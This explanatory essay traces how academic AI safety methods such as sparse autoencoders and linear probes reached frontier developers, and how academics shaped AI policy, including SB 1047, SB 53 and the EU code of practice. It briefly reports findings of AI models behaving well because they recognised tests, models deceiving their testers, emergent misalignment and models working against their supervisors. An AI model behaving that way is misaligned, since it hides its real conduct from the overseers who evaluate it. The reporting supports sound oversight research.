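The tool OpenAI used to look inside GPT-4o has a much longer academic history. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field, then at Cornell, wanted to know why cells in the visual cortex respond to short edges at particular angles. They had a program describe small patches of nature photographs as sums of basic elements, using as few elements as possible for each patch. The elements it learned looked like the edges those cells respond to. This method is called dictionary learning because the program learns a vocabulary in which every patch has a short description.

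In a language model the patches are replaced by the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. Single nodes are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated concepts. A small network called a sparse autoencoder turns such a list $x$ into a much longer list of features $f$, most of them zero, and rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from them. Training reduces

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

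where the first term penalises a bad reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Olshausen was himself a co-author of a 2021 paper that applied dictionary learning to a language model. In 2023 a small group of mostly independent researchers and a team at Anthropic published autoencoder results within weeks of each other. By May 2024 Anthropic had extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge that, when researchers turned it up, made the model claim to be the bridge. OpenAI did the same for GPT-4 with 16 million features, using a way of limiting them that came from the University of Toronto in 2013.

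Companies adopted the method for research, but there is less evidence that it affects products. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic used features to check whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised it was being tested. Anthropic found signs that this was so, reported them, and released the model. In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team announced that it was giving autoencoders a lower priority, after a simpler tool did better at the practical task of spotting harmful requests.

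A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers, trained to answer one yes-or-no question. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio described it in 2016 at the University of Montreal. In January 2026, Google DeepMind reported that it was using probes to detect misuse in public versions of Gemini.

Some academics think the companies, and researchers who follow their work, would have saved time by reading more of the existing research. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports complaints from language researchers that newcomers to interpretability skip the main academic venues and then "rediscover" existing methods. If they are right, citations in company papers will understate how much universities worked out first, and much of the older work had no influence because the people who could have used it had not heard of it.

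### The case against much influence

These cases were chosen because the research had a visible effect, and most academic safety papers have had no visible effect. Much of the relevant work now takes place outside universities, and Transformer describes safety research as moving to the companies and to nonprofits, which don't wait for conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. According to David Krueger of the University of Montreal, most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe" until quite recently. That has changed, and students now want to work on it, but in 2022 a developer with a safety question had few professors to consult.

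Secrecy at frontier developers makes it harder for academic work to influence their safety research, and harder for outsiders to detect when it has. *On closed-door AI safety research* gathers accounts from current and former staff. A former OpenAI engineer wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, who does safety research there, disagreed about work on the most extreme risks, but Steven Adler, who had left the company, remembered resistance to publishing on those risks. Google DeepMind reportedly holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Researchers at Anthropic said they were generally free to publish if they thought it was worth the time.

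The essay acknowledges that it is speculative in places and that lack of time may explain most of the silence. A former OpenAI employee gave Transformer a less innocent explanation, saying that policy, communications and legal staff search drafts for anything unflattering, and that people avoid projects they don't expect to get cleared. In either case, outsiders have to guess what a company already knows. A doctoral student may spend two years on a problem that a company has already solved but never wrote up, or avoid a problem because they wrongly assume that companies are working on it.

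The argument also concerns closed models. Anthropic has said since 2023 that safety research needs to be done on frontier systems, which would largely exclude universities. A 2026 analysis tested this claim on papers and posts from 2019 to 2025 that had appeared in yearly reviews of the field. It used a language model to rate how much each one's main result depended on a frontier model.

| Dependence on frontier models | Number | Share |
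|---|---|---|
| Used no AI model for the main result | 59 | 12% |
| Weaker models were enough | 248 | 52% |
| Better models strengthened the result but weren't essential | 157 | 33% |
| Impossible without a frontier model | 13 | 3% |

Among the quarter with the most citations a year, the last figure rises to 7 percent. It is highest, at 9 percent, for research on supervising models that might be working against their supervisors, which makes sense because weak models have little ability to subvert supervision. These labels are rough. The analyst checked ten by hand and agreed with five, although none of the disagreements concerned the last category. The analysis also can't include companies' unpublished research, where dependence on frontier models is probably most common.

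Even with those reservations, lack of access does not explain why academic safety research has had so little documented effect. GPT-4o showed emergent misalignment most clearly, for example, but Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later produced it in a model with half a billion parameters, which runs on a laptop. Access matters more afterwards, when someone has to check that a result from a small model holds in a large one. For the largest models, only the developer can do that properly. Papers with an author at a frontier developer made up 36 percent of the collection but 52 percent of its most cited quarter. As with the citation totals that Strauss and colleagues compiled, this may reflect attention as much as merit.

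### What has safety research secured so far?

Developers' use of safety research would matter less if that research did not make their models safe. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR had seen material that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and its best guess was that the claim is true. Its main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

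METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk. Some of the withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This judgement covers one company and one type of risk. It does not cover chatbots' politeness or their unwillingness to help with crimes, which human feedback and its successors do improve. Still, Anthropic employs some of the best safety researchers, who have full access to its models and can draw on every academic paper. If the risk was low in July mainly because of what Claude could not do, it depended on limits that Anthropic is working to remove, and the company released a stronger model in November.

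## Since 2023: Academics and AI policy

Since 2023, academics with very different views of AI have taken their arguments to governments, which can pass laws that bind developers who might otherwise ignore inconvenient safety research. Some warn of severe risks, such as engineered pandemics or systems that escape human control. Others think these warnings exaggerate what the technology can do, or distract from harm it already causes.

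### The letters of 2023

In an open letter in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk and Gary Marcus signed the letter, which eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures. No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

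The first work the letter cited was "Stochastic Parrots". Bender, Gebru and their two co-authors replied within days that they had argued nearly the opposite. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought its talk of powerful digital minds hid what companies were already doing to workers and to people whose data they took. Like the letter's signatories, they wanted regulation, and they called for laws that would make companies document their training data.

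That May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit run by Dan Hendrycks, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament and proposed an international panel of scientists to study AI. The company leaders' signatures may have impressed her as much as the professors' did. The statement asked for no particular policy, so its success is hard to judge.

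### A skeptic asks the Senate for strict rules

Marcus testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 beside Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He asked for a safety review, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, before companies release a system to very large numbers of people. He also wanted an agency that could monitor products after release and recall them, more money for safety research, and an international body to coordinate that research.

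His doubts about language models led to these proposals, since a system that invents facts and behaves unpredictably can do a lot of damage if 100 million people use it.

Congress enacted none of this. In September 2023 the subcommittee's chairman and its senior Republican published a plan for an independent body to license advanced models, but it never became law. The plan resembled Marcus's advice, but Altman had also proposed licensing at the same hearing, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Marcus influenced it.

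### Bengio's report and who borrowed from it

The British government hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the participating countries backed a scientific review with Bengio as chair. The first full *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The first had 96 expert contributors, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. Bengio is one of the best-known academics to warn of severe risks, but Narayanan and Kapoor also contributed.

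The report describes evidence and makes no policy recommendations, so it can influence policy only through the ideas and categories that others take from it. In California, an expert group advising the governor based its account of AI's abilities and risks directly on the 2025 edition. A state assembly committee then used the same edition to brief legislators, borrowing its definition of AGI and its division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects.

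Both documents also quote a passage about an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, their rules may turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for proof, a sudden advance may leave them no time to act. Officials can quote the passage to argue for either waiting or acting early, which helps explain why governments with different policies could all support the report. However, the United States declined to back the 2026 edition.

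### Professors on both sides of SB 1047

The best-documented case of academics trying to influence an AI law is California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. The bill would have required developers to test any model that cost more than $100 million to train and to take reasonable care against catastrophes. *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* explains that a developer could owe damages only if its model caused or materially enabled mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from something like a cyberattack, or a similarly grave harm. The model also had to exceed $100 million in cost and $10^{26}$ training operations, more than any model at the time. The developer would not be liable if it had taken reasonable care, or if a search engine or a weaker model could have caused the same harm.

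About 80 academics signed that letter, nearly half of them doctoral students. The signatories included Russell, Hinton, Bengio, Conitzer, Marcus and Brad Knox, whose early work on human feedback preceded the method behind ChatGPT. In the earlier *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), the four professors called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it required no licence and let companies assess their own risks.

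The rival *Open Letter*, which asked for a veto, had 228 signatories, most of them from companies and investment firms. The professors who signed included Ion Stoica and Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley, Surya Ganguli of Stanford, and Yann LeCun, who listed his New York University title although he was also Meta's chief AI scientist. Gonzalez wrote that the bill would kill the open-source models on which AI research, including safety research, depends. Ganguli wanted the state to regulate uses of AI instead of its development. Neither argued that AI was too weak to be dangerous. LeCun does think fears of AI taking over are science fiction, but the most common academic objection was about access to open models, a concern researchers could hold whatever they believed about AGI.

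Supporters replied that the bill covered only extremely expensive models, and that the academics who signed the first letter worked with open models themselves. They accepted that the bill might make a company hesitate before releasing a very powerful open model, and thought that was good, since nobody can recall published weights. Gonzalez's objection is stronger for later years than for 2024, when no open model met the threshold. University research increasingly depends on large models that companies give away, and liability could have made the companies stop.

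### How one professor's objection travelled

The most influential academic opponent of the bill was Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose ImageNet photographs had made the 2012 breakthrough possible. On 6 August 2024, she argued in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm...* (Li, 2024) that the bill would damage smaller developers and open-source work. She also warned that it would "cripple public sector and academic AI research" (quoted in Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*). The state's chamber of commerce promoted her article the next day.

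Within weeks, eight members of Congress had asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, joined them, and Fortune (2024) described the group as siding with Li. In *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely reports that the congressional letter and Pelosi's statement both cited Li's article prominently, and complains that neither mentioned her business interests. TIME reported that her new company, worth $1 billion, had received money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm campaigning against the bill. That doesn't make her argument wrong, but politicians presented her as an independent academic when she was also the founder of a company funded by an opponent of the bill.

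In a letter to the speaker of the state assembly, House Science Committee Democrats argued for waiting because AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and the standards and tests that SB 1047 would rely on were badly underdeveloped. The bill's academic supporters replied that companies had already promised to run such tests, so the law would only hold them to that promise. Still, the late start on safety research at universities may have helped the bill's opponents, who would have lost one of their more respectable arguments if researchers had developed better tests by 2024.

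Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September, but wrote that he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve and that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill chose models by their cost and size, when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it applied the same strict standards to trivial uses as to risky ones. He wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

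Newsom did not mention open models in his veto message, though they were central to Li's case, so her influence on his decision looks indirect. Her article gave politicians who opposed the bill an academic authority to cite, but the industry was lobbying hard anyway and might have obtained the veto without her. Her influence on the alternative to the bill is much clearer, because Newsom asked her to help write it.

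### What California's experts recommended and what became law

Li led the new group with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It included people from both sides of the earlier fight. Gonzalez was a senior adviser. Stoica and Narayanan reviewed a draft, as did Bengio, Lessig and three other signers of the academics' letter.

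The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025 and took no position on any bill. They based their advice on "trust but verify", meaning that developers know most about their models but outsiders should be able to check developers' claims. Tobacco and oil companies, for example, had kept their own evidence of harm from the public. Between the March draft and the final version, the group added new evidence about biological weapons and about models that deceive their testers. Much of this evidence came from system cards by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so even an independent panel of professors depended heavily on what companies chose to disclose.

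Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving a frontier model. Its strictest duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares the law with the group's main recommendations.

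| The experts' advice | What SB 53 requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety practices | Large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it | Adopted |
| Publish tests made before release | Large developers summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk | Adopted for those risks |
| Publish how companies protect unreleased weights | The plan must cover this, with redactions allowed | Adopted |
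| Publish how companies acquire training data | Nothing | Left out |
| Publish how people use the models | Intended uses only | Mostly left out |
| Have independent parties assess risks | Large developers disclose how far outsiders took part | Mostly left out |
| Protect outside researchers who test models | Nothing | Left out |
| Protect whistleblowers, perhaps including contractors | Protection for employees who work on the risk of critical incidents | Partly adopted |
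| Make developers report incidents and let users do so | Reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may also report | Adopted |
| Don't rely on computing power alone, and avoid general measures of company size | $10^{26}$ operations, plus revenue for the strictest duties | Largely ignored |
| Make thresholds easy to revise | A state department recommends changes each year, but the legislature must make them | Partly adopted |

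A separate California law from 2024 already required some disclosure of training data, which partly explains that gap. The threshold is harder to explain. The law Newsom signed uses computing power to decide which models it covers and revenue to decide which companies face the most requirements. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that computing power is a poor guide to risk and that a small company can build a very influential model, as the Chinese firm DeepSeek had. Newsom had made a similar complaint in his earlier veto.

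### How strong is the link?

The law's link to the report is unusually well documented in official sources. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) told legislators that SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) found that it adopts key elements of the experts' work. The law's opening findings mention both the working group and its report.

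The law's wording is even better evidence. One of its findings, on giving companies incentives to protect consumers and follow good safety practices, repeats a principle from the report word for word. Another repeats the report's list of key instruments for increasing transparency, keeping whistleblower protections and public information sharing but omitting third-party evaluations.

Bommasani and colleagues had said that a good threshold depends on how early a developer can know whether it applies, how easy the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to consider the same three things, in the same order, when it reviews the threshold each year. A study that counted citations to academic papers would miss this borrowing, because the law cites no papers.

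It is less certain that California would have passed a different law without the report. SB 1047 had already included published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster for researchers. The exclusion of harm that a model makes no easier to cause than other sources do also has a precedent in SB 1047, as the academics' letter shows. SB 53 also drew on voluntary commitments by leading companies, which Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill would turn into law. The academics' most important contribution was probably to help design a bill that Newsom could sign after he had rejected SB 1047, mainly by concentrating on disclosure and leaving out the earlier bill's liability for disasters.

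Legislators then responded to lobbying by removing several provisions that would have let outsiders verify what companies disclosed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments to meet opponents' concerns dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, removed contractors from the whistleblower protection and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in just over $500 million. The amendments also made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm. For example, a developer need not report the theft of a frontier model's weights as such an incident until it has led to death or injury, when it may be too late to do much about it.

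The experts had asked for both trust and verification, but the law California enacted relies mostly on trust, with penalties for lying. It is still useful because it requires large developers to follow the plans they publish and to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Outsiders otherwise know very little about these models. New York enacted a law with a similar compromise in December 2025.

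### Academics write the details in Europe

In Europe, legislators wrote the main law, then let independent experts fill in much of the detail. The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, with more for models that pose "systemic risk". The European Commission appointed chairs and vice-chairs to draft a code of practice that explains how companies can meet those duties. Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the group on identifying and assessing it. Rishi Bommasani and Anka Reuel of Stanford, who also worked on the California report, were vice-chairs.

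The code appeared in July 2025. It requires developers of the most capable models to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also calls for independent outside evaluators to test those models, with some exceptions, a provision close to the one California removed. An earlier draft also required every developer to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the final version does not. Academics who warn of severe risks therefore got more of what they wanted than those who study discrimination.

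OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The code is voluntary because companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, but the Act's requirements are legally binding. The chairs' work is therefore more directly linked to companies' obligations than the California group's was. But the chairs worked within limits that legislators had set, and revised their drafts after comments from companies, civil society groups and governments.

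### Slow adoption as an argument for policy

It is harder to tell whether Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI is a "normal technology", which will change society over decades, has influenced government. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 makes a similar point, calling the slow adoption of AI, especially in large organisations, the main bottleneck. The following month David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that predictions of a rapid takeoff to superintelligence had been wrong. Neither statement shows that Narayanan and Kapoor changed anyone's mind, since officials who wanted less regulation had their own reasons to favour such arguments.

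The same premise can also support quite different policies. The Action Plan treats slow adoption as a problem the government should fix by removing obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor think it gives society time to prepare, and they want institutions to use that time. In November 2025 they published a list of shared views with members of the team behind "AI 2027", a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides wanted more transparency and reporting from companies, and governments that are better at tracking what happens inside the industry. SB 53 is roughly the kind of law that people on both sides could accept, which may be one reason academic advice has been most successful on disclosure. Agreement is much harder on measures that would slow development, because their value depends on how soon dangerous systems will arrive.

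### Who set the terms in 2026?

In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not require licensing. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The department allowed them back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, calls the result licensing in practice.

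This came closer to the pre-release review Marcus had wanted than anything Congress has passed, but no public record connects it to him. It also lacks much of what would make such a review trustworthy. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outside researchers cannot tell which tests officials use or what would make a model fail.

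On 28 July more than 1,100 company employees made the next major proposal in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Academics had been prominent in the 2023 call for a pause, which no leading company had followed. The employees asked for something less drastic. They had more to lose by signing than the academics did, and they could describe from experience how much research their models already did.

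Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor, but he still opposed a general pause. Amodei had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016, when he worked at Google, and independent testing was one of the main recommendations of California's experts. The ideas therefore have a partly academic history, but a chief executive chose which to promote and how far they should go.

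Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company wants rules that keep out competitors. The charge is reasonable for assessments and inspections, because a rich company can absorb their costs more easily than a new one. It fits less well for the waiting period, which would delay whichever company had the strongest model, quite possibly Anthropic. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which makes legislation more likely, though a law would ordinarily need President Trump's signature.

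On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's laws against unfair business practices, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. As evidence of the danger, they cite warnings by the companies' own leaders, which the companies cannot easily dismiss as speculation by professors who have never built a frontier model.
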